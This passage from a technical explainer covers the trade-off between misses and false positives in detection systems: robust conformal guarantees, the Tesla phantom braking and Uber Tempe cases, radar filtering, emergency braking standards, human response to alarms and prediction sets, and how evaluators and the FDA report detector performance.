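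The researchers also offer an alternative that leaves the sets unchanged. It uses further labelled images to bound how far an attack could reduce the coverage of ordinary sets, and the bound holds for every attack size at once. A user who needs small sets can then keep them and at least know the risk.

#### A stricter budget in disguise

Random noise gives another way to obtain the bounds. If the system adds strong noise to every image before classifying it, two images that differ only slightly become hard to tell apart, so the probability of including a label can't differ much between them. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, apply this argument directly to coverage. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ,

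coverage under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With 90% coverage, r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, an attack can reduce coverage to 78% at worst. To guarantee 90% under attack, the engineer therefore has to calibrate for 96.3%, which cuts the miss budget from 10% to 3.7%. Robustness then has the same price as any stricter miss budget, and the price depends on how far the scores of true and false items overlap.

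The test used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and the system had to mask the pixels that might show a pedestrian. The limit on missed pedestrian pixels was 15%, which the formula tightens to about 10% with r = 0.06 and σ = 0.25. Under the tighter limit, the mask grew from 18.9% of the image to 25.2%. Pedestrians took up only 1.6% of the image, so even a mask that covered all of them would be only about 6% correct, compared with 8.5% without the protection.

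The method needs one run of the network per image, whereas earlier noise-based methods need around a hundred to produce sets of similar size. With a large network, it processed 5,000 ImageNet images in under three minutes, compared with almost six hours for the earlier methods. But its sets vary more from run to run, and its guarantee holds on average over the noise, so an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it.

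A later paper by the same researchers, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), reduces the computation needed for a related kind of proof, which shows that a small change to the input can't alter a network's single answer. The standard method runs the network about 2,000 times per image and can certify 70% of ImageNet images at a distance of 0.14. The new version needs 51 runs and certifies 56%, but it allows a small share of wrong certificates, limited to 5% on average. The researchers point out that this limit need not hold for any particular class or subgroup, which is the same weakness that average recall guarantees have.

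All these proofs cover only small changes. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a patch that covers 1% of the image and changes each colour value by 0.5 moves the image a distance of about 19. The examples above cover distances of 0.25 or less, so a printed patch or thick fog is far outside their range. A robust guarantee also requires the original images to resemble the calibration data, so it gives no extra protection against the kind of change that made the organ thresholds fail.

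## Braking, alarms and human review

Once a system is in use, how much a false positive matters depends on what it leads to, such as a car braking or a person having to check it. Some of the best-documented cases are cars that brake when nothing is in the way.

### Unexpected braking in Teslas

In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating sudden braking, which drivers call "phantom braking", in 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. It closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. The closing report, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), covers braking while adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on.

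In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. A loss of 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 0.34 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity.

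| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Cars covered | 695,000 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 |
| Complaints to Tesla | 25,731 |
| Total without duplicates | 25,900 |
| Crashes | 0 |
| Injuries | 0 |

NHTSA closed the case because it saw little demonstrated hazard. The cars had stayed in their lanes, and the braking had not brought following vehicles close enough to cause a collision. Reported incidents had also fallen, from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA adds that closing the case does not rule out a safety defect.

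The complaints are consistent and show that the problem was real and widespread, but not how often it happened. There were 37 complaints per 1,000 cars, but some owners may have complained several times and others never. NHTSA also lists 3,547 unique vehicles without explaining which complaints they account for. If they account for all of them, only 0.5% of the cars were involved. To compare braking systems, an engineer would need a rate per mile driven, which neither figure provides.

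Publicity also affects the number of complaints. NHTSA had received 99 by the end of 2021 and 314 when it opened the investigation seven weeks later, and it notes that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage. The later decline is also hard to interpret. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to address the problem, and they may well have worked, but drivers may also have got used to the braking or stopped reporting it.

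The most reassuring figure is that none of the 25,900 complaints involved a crash. In a random sample of all phantom braking events, that would put the crash rate below about one in 8,600, with 95% confidence. But the complaints are not a random sample, and a driver whose car was hit from behind might have contacted an insurer instead of Tesla or NHTSA. Even a rate of one in 100,000 would matter if there were millions of events.

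The drivers also helped limit the harm from unnecessary braking. They could see that the road was clear and pressed the accelerator within seconds, so the record provides little evidence of what the same braking would do in a driverless car.

Complaints about false braking also don't measure how often the cars failed to react to real obstacles. An update can reduce false braking by improving perception or by requiring more evidence before the car slows down, and the second approach may cause more misses. NHTSA's closing report gives no miss rate from before or after the updates, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

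### The one-second delay in Tempe

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how a measure against false alarms can also hold back a real alarm. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the vehicle, a Volvo, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

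Uber's engineers worried that the system would detect hazards that didn't exist and make extreme manoeuvres to avoid them, so they defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. When the system detected an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system didn't alert the operator when it began.

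After that second, if braking within those limits could still prevent the crash, the system braked up to the limits. If it couldn't, the system sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. The engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

The system's record of the last seconds shows how late the emergency began.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
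|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still with no predicted conflict |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, could no longer steer around her, and began the one-second delay |
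| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

Under a guarantee that limits only missed objects, this pedestrian would count as found, because the system detected something in the right place 5.6 seconds before impact. The failure was in how the system used that detection. Each time it reclassified the object, it discarded the earlier positions, so it could not work out that the object was moving across the road. It also had no way to anticipate a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk.

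#### What the delay contributed

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, not the delay. Contributing factors included Uber's weak safety procedures and poor oversight of its operators. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the delay began, the car was moving at 43.2 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², which was above the system's limit of 7 m/s² but below the average of 9 m/s² that the police calculated the car could reach on that road. Braking immediately at the system's limit would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph.

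However, the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. If the engineers had removed the delay but kept that limit, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at between 30 and 35 mph, and even this assumes that the system would brake for a crash it couldn't prevent. The delay was therefore harmful mainly in combination with the other restrictions. The NTSB similarly accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

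The delay applied only when the car needed to brake hard, which is when a false alarm is most disruptive but also when a true one is most urgent. At 43 mph, a car travels 19 metres in a second. Filtering alarms by the severity of the response therefore delays the most urgent true alarms.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, though for other reasons. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

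After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay, let the system brake hard to soften a crash, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase to 20 m/s³. It reported no increase in false alarms. This is weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary, because Uber was now testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph before. The system's perception had also improved, which may have removed much of the need for the delay. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the system recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

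### Filtering radar without losing pedestrians

Production cars filter false alarms too. *SAFERad*, a paper by engineers at Porsche, describes a conventional radar filter common in driver-assistance systems, where the driver remains in charge. Radar returns many spurious points, and the filter deletes those with weak reflections because they are the least likely to be real. But pedestrians also reflect radar weakly. The engineers write that such a system works well in almost all cases but occasionally misses objects, a tradeoff that keeps false braking rare.

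This compromise depends on the driver, who can brake for whatever the radar misses. In a driverless car, nobody can make up for a miss, so the engineers looked for a way to keep the weak reflections that matter. They score each radar point by how fast the car would hit it, how close it is to the car's planned path and how little distance remains for stopping. The system then stops deleting weak reflections around high-scoring points for the next five measurements.

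The engineers tested this on RadarScenes, a public collection of radar recordings, in scenes at up to 30 km/h, because their main interest was automated parking. The recordings contained hardly any dangerous situations, so they redirected the car's planned path towards pedestrians and cyclists. This gave 187,106 critical points, meaning radar points on people the car would now hit.

At the lower of two cut-offs, the score flagged 95.0% of the critical points with a precision of 3.7%. The higher cut-off raised precision only to 4.4% and lowered recall to 74.8%. Precision stays low because the score measures danger and does not distinguish a person from a lamp post, and only 1.2% of all radar points came from pedestrians or cyclists.

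These false positives only keep weak points for the next step, which groups nearby points into clusters that may become objects. They don't make the car brake by themselves. The table shows the results of the grouping step for the strictest and mildest filters at the lower cut-off.

| Filter | Critical points in a cluster | All points in clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest, conventional | 0.04% | 0.16 million |
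| Strictest, with danger score | 76.3% | 3.96 million |
| Mildest, conventional | 32.3% | 4.28 million |
| Mildest, with danger score | 77.5% | 7.60 million |

The strictest filter with the danger score clustered more than twice as many critical points as the mildest conventional filter, but slightly fewer points overall. Here, relaxing the filter selectively worked better than relaxing it everywhere. A simpler score based on relative speed clustered more of the critical points (82.0% against 76.6% with a medium filter) but produced more than twice as many false flags. The engineers warn that the extra false flags would make the car stop far more often.

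The engineers could not measure false braking itself, because the labels in RadarScenes don't distinguish noise from fixed objects such as pillars and guard rails. They estimate that confirming an object by building a stable track takes another three to five measurements, or about 0.15 to 0.25 seconds. A car at 30 km/h moves up to about two metres in that time, compared with about 19 metres during Uber's one-second delay at 43 mph.

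### A standard that tests both errors

Regulators can require carmakers to limit both errors. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) created FMVSS 127, which requires new cars and light trucks to warn the driver of an imminent collision and to brake if the driver brakes too lightly or not at all. NHTSA estimates that each year the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries.

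In the detection tests, the car approaches another vehicle or a pedestrian dummy and must not touch it. NHTSA's 2023 proposal capped the speed of tests with a vehicle ahead at 50 mph, or 62 mph if the driver also brakes. Some pedestrian tests take place in the dark, when 77% of pedestrian deaths occur.

Two further tests check for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches. The plate reflects radar strongly but is safe to cross. In the other, the car drives between two parked cars. Both tests take place at 50 mph (80 km/h), and the automatic system must not add 0.25 g or more to the peak deceleration from the driver's own braking.

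A car cannot pass all the tests by always braking, because it would fail on the steel plate, or by never braking, because it would hit the dummy.

Passing both kinds of test still doesn't establish a miss rate or a false alarm rate. A car that brakes falsely on one in every 10,000 steel plates would almost certainly pass, and an engineer would need about 30,000 runs without a false activation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that. The two scenarios also leave out the shadows that Tesla drivers described. The braking in a typical complaint, about 0.34 g, would exceed the 0.25 g limit, but that limit applies to automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA treats as separate from the cruise control functions in the Tesla case.

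#### The proposed delay

The standard has been in effect since July 2024, but large carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small ones have a year longer. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Despite the announcement's title, the extension is only a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is published in the Federal Register.

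The stated reason is that, in preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. But NHTSA also asks for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Carmakers can often make cars detect pedestrians earlier in the dark by having them act on weaker evidence, but this also produces more false braking.

The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The dispute is over how well automatic braking must work, since nearly all new cars already have it. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurance-funded research institute IIHS, reports that 20 manufacturers have now fitted it to nearly all their vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the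 United States, under a voluntary agreement. But NHTSA points out that the agreement's performance tests don't cover speeds above 25 mph, where most deaths and injuries happen.

### People who choose from a set

When a person makes the decision, false items can mislead as well as take up time. Prediction sets might still help, because a large set indicates that the model is unsure. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in a preregistered randomized trial. Some participants saw conformal sets, which grow as the model becomes less confident, while others saw fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee. Participants were more accurate with the conformal sets, by a statistically significant margin.

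Both kinds of set had the same guaranteed coverage, so a better guarantee can't explain the gain. Conformal sets contain fewer false items in easy cases and more in hard ones, and people can also see from a set's size when to be careful. The trial doesn't show which of these two effects mattered more.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found more mixed results when it compared conformal sets with the model's single best guess and with a fixed number of top guesses. On easy images, people did no better with conformal sets, and sometimes worse. Conformal sets had some advantage on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small. The coverage guarantee is least secure for those images.

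In both experiments, the benefit depended on how false items were distributed over cases, but the results differ on whether it extends to easy cases. Part of this difference may come from what the sets were compared with. A single confident guess is hard to beat when the model is nearly always right, but the trial by Cresswell and colleagues mainly compared sets with other sets.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general objection, that the value of prediction sets to human decision-makers remains hard to establish because it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to what people want and how they use the set. One person may pick the most familiar label in the set, while another may ignore the set unless it has only one member. Their accuracy may differ greatly even though both get the same 95% guarantee. The paper also compares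 sets with calibrated probabilities, which show how likely each label is. The trial's result doesn't answer the objection, since conformal sets can beat fixed-size sets and still be less useful than good probabilities.

#### How large should the set be?

If people have to choose from the set, their accuracy is

accuracy = coverage × share of correct choices when the set contains the truth.

A larger set is more likely to include the correct label but can make people less likely to choose it, so the highest recall need not give the best decisions. As an invented example, suppose that sets with 90% coverage contain two labels on average, and people choose correctly 92% of the time when the set includes the correct label. Their overall accuracy is 82.8%. If raising coverage to 99% takes six labels and lowers that 92% to 80%, overall accuracy falls to 79.2%.

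In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024) build on this relationship by looking for the sets that help people make the best predictions. In their study of 2,751 participants, people could do better when they had to choose from the set than when they were free to overrule it. That freedom protects against sets that omit the right answer, but it also lets people reject good advice. Forcing a choice is hard to defend in medicine, because a doctor who sees that the right diagnosis is missing has to be able to add it.

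Large sets also take time to review. If we assume a radiologist needs five seconds to dismiss a false box, the 118 false positives per scan that Hulsman and colleagues measured under the broadest definition of a nodule add almost ten minutes. When only nodules marked by at least three radiologists count, the 2.25 false positives per scan add about 11 seconds. A tired radiologist might spend less time on each box and dismiss a real nodule along with the false positives.

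### When alarms stop working

People respond to an alarm partly according to how often it has been right. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied students who had to react to alarms while doing another task. About 90% of them matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so they answered fewer alarms when more of them were false. Most of the others responded to nearly all alarms or to almost none.

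If people can't tell true alarms from false ones, this behaviour can cancel the benefit of higher recall. Under matching, the share of alarms that people answer equals the system's precision, so

share of real hazards that get a response = recall × precision.

If people respond to a share of alarms equal to the system's precision, a system with 90% recall and 75% precision gets a response to 67.5% of hazards. Reducing its threshold to reach 98% recall at 25% precision lowers the share of hazards that get a response to 24.5%.

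These people respond too rarely according to the cost rule. Someone who considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm should act on every alarm that is at least 5% likely to be true, so ignoring three-quarters of alarms with 25% precision is a mistake. But a designer who uses that rule to choose a threshold assumes that people will follow it too. The students had little at stake, so a firefighter or a nurse may respond more often. Anyone who can quickly check an alarm can decide better by checking than by answering a fixed share of alarms.

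Frequent false alarms may also affect how people behave when no alarm sounds. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well while the alarm is silent. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance and misses only reliance. In the experiment, 32 students tracked a target while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, but false alarms reduced both, and they lowered overall performance more than misses did.

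That result contradicts the usual view that a miss is the worse error, but it doesn't overturn that view, because the experiment measured performance on a simulated task in which nobody could be hurt. The result does weaken Zandi and colleagues' argument that pedestrians can ignore a warning device's false alerts. If false alerts also make people trust the device less when it is silent, they do harm even when nobody acts on them.

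Keeping alarms rare doesn't guarantee attention either. Uber's vehicles had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the operator had little to do for most of the trip. NTSB investigators found that the operator looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. They attributed this to automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person in each vehicle and installed a camera that sounds a chime if the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

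## How evaluators should report the trade-off

People and machines can handle only a limited number of false positives, so anyone deciding whether to use a detector needs to know how many it produces at the chosen threshold. The figures researchers usually publish don't show this number.

### What the usual figures leave out

The standard benchmark score for detectors is average precision. An evaluator sorts all the boxes by confidence, computes precision and recall after each one, and takes the area under the precision-recall curve. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this area over the object classes. Taylor and colleagues point out that the area combines all thresholds, so it doesn't show the misses or false positives at the threshold the system will use.

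Two hypothetical detectors look for the same 1,000 objects. Detector A finds 80% of them without a false positive, but its precision drops to 10% at any higher recall. Detector B has 82% precision at every recall.

| Detector | Average precision | False positives at 80% recall | False positives at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 0 | 8,550 |
| B | 82% | 176 | 209 |

A is better for a user who needs 80% recall, but at 95% recall it produces about 40 times as many false positives as B.

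A coverage figure describes a single threshold but leaves out the size of the sets. Taylor and colleagues found an example when they repeated some of Andéol and colleagues' COCO experiments with YOLOv8x. In one experiment, the published boxes had an average stretch of 4.54, while the boxes in the repeat needed only 1.24. The likely cause is an error in the published software, which misplaces boxes when it processes several images of different sizes at once. Processing eight images at a time lowered the detector's average precision from 45.1% to 10.7%, and in a smaller run with 300 test images it raised the stretch from 1.24 to 4.70.

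The margin loss was close to its 5% budget in both the original experiment and the repeat, because calibration widens misplaced boxes until they cover enough of each object. Someone who checked only the guarantee would have missed the error. It probably also inflated the YOLOv8x boxes in Andéol and colleagues' comparison with DETR, which is a good reason to report software versions and settings.

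Average set size can hide very large sets. When Taylor and colleagues kept every box that scored at least 0.001, the COCO test images had 50.8 boxes on average, with a median of 30 and a maximum of 741. A cap of 300 boxes per image, which their driving system uses, would discard 441 of those 741. Averages can also hide how false positives cluster. A detector with two false boxes in every image has the same mean as one with 40 in every twentieth image, but the second is far more likely to block every lane at once.

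### A stricter score for runways

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) adapts average precision instead of replacing it. The paper studies a landing system that finds the runway in a camera image, crops the image to that box, and then locates the runway's corners to work out the aircraft's position. The position becomes unreliable if the crop contains fewer than three corners.

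Their score, conformal average precision, therefore counts a box as correct only if it encloses the whole runway and has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the labelled box. For an enclosing box, IoU is the labelled area divided by the box's area, so a correct box can have at most twice the labelled area, and a detector can't score well by returning huge boxes.

The researchers tested two detectors with and without a margin calibrated to enclose the runway at least 70% of the time. The table shows the results for margins of a fixed number of pixels.

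| Detector | Ordinary mAP | Conformal mAP | Runways enclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 96.9% | 0.8% | – |
| YOLOv5 with margin | 92.7% | 56.9% | 77.1% |
| YOLOv6 | 98.1% | 1.3% | – |
| YOLOv6 with margin | 95.1% | 55.8% | 75.7% |

Hardly any box enclosed the whole runway, even though the ordinary scores were near-perfect. Adding margins averaging seven to nine pixels per side fixed most of this.

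The new score is hard to interpret, though, because it still averages over confidence thresholds. Suppose 77% of boxes enclose the runway and confidence doesn't indicate which ones. Precision then stays near 77% while recall rises to 77%, and the area under the curve is about 0.77 × 0.77 = 59%, close to the measured 56.9%. A score of 57% therefore looks worse than the underlying result, in which about three in four boxes enclosed the runway. A pilot or regulator would learn more from the share of runways enclosed and the size of the boxes. Each image in this test also had only one labelled runway, so the score is untested on images with several.

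### What the report should contain

A report needs ten items for readers to work out what the detector would do in their own setting.

| Item | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The guarantee: its loss, the miss budget α, and whether it holds on average or with high probability | "95% recall" can mean several different promises |
| The matching rule and the source of the labels | Both affect what counts as a miss or a false positive |
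| The number of calibration cases and how the team collected them | These determine how strict a guarantee is possible and which cases it covers |
| Recall on separate test data, with an interval | The guarantee describes the calibration procedure, while the test describes this particular threshold |
| False positives per image and precision, at the same threshold as recall | Figures from different thresholds can describe a system that doesn't exist |
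| The median, high percentiles and maximum of the set size | The worst images may overwhelm a planner or a reviewer |
| The recall ceiling | No threshold can recover the objects above it |
| Results for each group and condition | A good average can hide a group with many misses |
| Prevalence in the test data and in use | Precision in the field depends on it |
| The action taken on a flag | It determines the harm a false positive does |

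Evaluators should state the guarantee in a full sentence. Instead of "Guaranteed 95% recall", they could write "The detector misses at most 5% of the pedestrians in an image, averaged over calibration sets of 999 images and over new images from the same streets." This makes clear that the guarantee does not hold for each individual pedestrian or for other streets.

An evaluator can compute the interval on measured recall with the bootstrap. The evaluator draws images from the test set at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test set, then computes recall on the sample. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing whole images keeps the objects in each image together, so the interval accounts for misses that tend to occur in the same image. The method fails if the detector missed nothing, because every sample then also has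 perfect recall and the interval has no width. In that case, the evaluator has to use an exact binomial calculation instead.

### The free-response curve

A free-response curve shows the whole trade-off in one graph by plotting recall, or sensitivity, against the average number of false positives per image. Each point corresponds to a threshold, and lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right. The curve does not require a false alarm rate, so it suits object detectors.

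The next table gives points on the curve of a hypothetical pedestrian detector, tested on 1,000 images with 2,400 pedestrians. The last column compares each threshold with the one above it.

| Threshold | Recall | False positives per image | Extra false positives per extra pedestrian found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 82.0% | 0.1 | – |
| 0.40 | 90.0% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 94.0% | 1.3 | 9.4 |
| 0.12 | 96.3% | 3.9 | 48 |
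| 0.05 | 97.5% | 14 | 337 |
| 0.001 | 98.2% | 55 | 2,412 |

The curve flattens as it moves right, so each further pedestrian detected adds more false positives. A logarithmic horizontal axis keeps both ends readable. The top right end, where the threshold is lowest, shows the highest recall the detector can reach.

To mark a guarantee on the curve, the evaluator draws a horizontal line at the promised recall, 1 − α, and a dot at the threshold chosen by calibration, with intervals for both recall and false positives. The curve has to come from separate test data, so the dot may lie slightly off the line. Hulsman and colleagues mark their lung nodule thresholds this way, and for one random split under the broadest definition of a nodule, the dot fell a little below 90%, which a guarantee that holds on average allows. An evaluator who adjusts the threshold until the dot meets the line has used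 the test data for calibration and needs new data to measure the result.

The vertical axis of a free-response curve should use the same average as the guarantee. These curves usually show recall over all objects, but Hulsman and colleagues plot recall averaged over scans, which is what they guarantee. They warn that if difficult nodules are concentrated in a few scans, a system tuned on the usual curve can do badly on those patients while its overall recall looks good.

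### Fixing the false positives instead

An evaluator can also fix the false alarm rate and report the resulting recall. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) do this in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* for a monitor meant to recognize images in which the detector YOLOv8l has missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model, and rejects the image if the two don't fit together. The researchers set the monitor's threshold so that it wrongly rejected 5% of the validation images in which the detector had found everyone. They then measured the detector's recall on the images the monitor accepted.

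| Test images | Recall without a monitor | Recall on accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unfamiliar kinds, including bad weather, cartoons and tattoos | 29.1% | 34.2% |

Fixing the false alarm rate allows a fair comparison of monitors, and the best competing method in the main comparison reached only 69.1% on COCO. But the 84.5% leaves out everyone in the rejected images, and Zimmermann and colleagues don't report how many people that was. The detector found 84.5% of the people in accepted images and 64.3% of people overall, so the accepted images contained at most 76% of the people (64.3 / 84.5) and the rejected images at least 24%. That minimum assumes the detector found nobody in the rejected images. If it found 45% of the people there, the rejected images contained just over half of all the people.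 A car that has to slow down or call for help whenever the monitor rejects an image would do so very often.

The 5% also applies only to ordinary COCO photographs. The researchers used the same threshold on the unfamiliar images, where the false alarm rate could be quite different. Their conclusion reports 85% recall on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but their results average 34.2% on the unfamiliar ones. A table of results by condition lets readers catch such a mistake.

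The user's strictest limit determines which quantity to fix. A safety requirement usually limits misses, and the number of false positives then varies with the conditions. A control room that can check only 20 alarms a night has to limit alarms and accept whatever recall that allows. A limit on alarms is easier to monitor in use than a limit on misses, because staff notice false alarms but often have no record of misses.

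Evaluators can serve both kinds of user by reporting two points on the free-response curve. For the invented pedestrian detector, they would report 3.9 false positives per image at the threshold calibrated for 95% recall, and 90% recall for a user who can accept at most 0.4 false positives per image.

### How many objects the test needs

Strong claims about recall need large test sets. If a detector's true miss rate is p, it finds all of n independent objects with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this probability first drops below 5% at n = 299. So if a detector finds all 299 independent objects in a test, the result supports a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

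A single miss raises the number considerably.

| Misses in the test | Objects needed to support a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

The evaluator has to choose a row before testing. If the evaluator plans for 299 objects and extends the test to 473 after a miss, a poor detector gets a second chance to pass, so the confidence is lower than 95%.

Good detectors also often fail the smallest test. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would find all 299 objects only 22% of the time. If the test used 1,049 objects and allowed up to five misses, the same detector would pass 57% of the time.

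Objects in the same image are rarely independent, so the test needs more objects. If each image contains five pedestrians and the correlation between misses in an image is 0.3, the test needs about 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many pedestrians, or 658 instead of 299. The correlation is usually unknown, so counting images is safer. If the detector misses nobody in 299 independent images, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such images contain a miss. A claim about night-time or children needs 299 cases from that group alone.

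### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration reviews software that marks possible abnormalities on medical scans. Its *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) contains non-binding recommendations on what manufacturers should submit before they sell the software. The recommendations cover much of the list above.

The FDA asks for sensitivity and a measure of false positives, such as the average number per case, at every operating point a doctor can select. Each estimate should have a confidence interval. Manufacturers should also include free-response curves and separate results for relevant groups, such as lesions of different sizes. They have to choose and justify the matching rule before the test, then show how the results change under other overlap criteria. If experts provide the labels, the analysis should account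 for disagreement among them.

Evaluators should report false positives separately for patients with and without the abnormality, so that a hospital can adjust the figures to its own mix of patients. Suppose software makes three false marks per abnormal scan and one per normal scan. The average is two false marks per scan on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 1.02 in a screening programme where 1% of scans are abnormal.

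Two more FDA recommendations would be useful outside medicine. FDA discourages manufacturers from testing new versions on old test cases, because the software can gradually become tuned to them. Manufacturers that do reuse cases should limit how often they do so, log every access and show developers only summary results. FDA also recommends comparing the marks that two devices make, because devices with similar sensitivity and false positive rates may mark different structures. For example, an update may find as many nodules as the old version but miss some that the old version found.

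FDA's companion document, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), covers studies of how well doctors read scans with the software's help. It lists the number of marks the software makes among the factors that may affect doctors' performance, so good sensitivity alone doesn't show that the software helps.

These documents cover measured performance, so a manufacturer that relies on a calibrated guarantee would have to add the guarantee's exact terms. The suggested average number of false marks per case could also hide a few scans with very many.

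In April 2026, the FDA denied a petition to exempt several related kinds of radiology software from review before sale. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists variable performance and the risk of false results among the FDA's reasons. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the petition would have let manufacturers assess the risk of their own devices.

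### One detector, two uses

The report below is for the invented pedestrian detector at its calibrated threshold of 0.12.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | With 95% probability over calibration sets, the detector misses on average at most 5% of the pedestrians in a new image from the same source |
| Matching rule | One box per pedestrian, which must enclose the whole pedestrian and have an IoU of at least 0.5 |
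| Labels | Two annotators, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Calibration data | 1,500 images with pedestrians, each from a different drive |
| Test data | 1,000 images from other drives, 800 of them with pedestrians |
| Recall | 96.2% per image (95% interval 95.1–97.2%), and 96.3% over all 2,400 pedestrians |
| False positives per image | Mean 3.9, median 1, 90th percentile 11, 99th percentile 38, maximum 64 |
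| Precision | 37% |
| Recall ceiling | 98.2% |
| Prevalence in the test | 2.4 pedestrians per image |
| Action on a flag | Emergency braking, or blurring of photographs |

The detector passes its recall target, since even the lower end of the interval is above 95%. The results by condition are less even.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 700 | 300 |
| Pedestrians | 1,900 | 500 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 98.4% (97.7–99.0%) | 88.0% (84.4–91.2%) |
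| False positives per image | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Precision | 64% | 13% |
| Recall ceiling | 99.6% | 93.0% |

A carmaker wants to use the detector for automatic emergency braking. At night it misses 12% of pedestrians, and no threshold can raise recall to 95% because the ceiling is 93%. With a camera that takes ten images a second, the detector would also produce 95 false boxes a second at night. Even if only 1% of them were in the car's path and later checks removed 99.9% of those, the car would brake unnecessarily about three times an hour.

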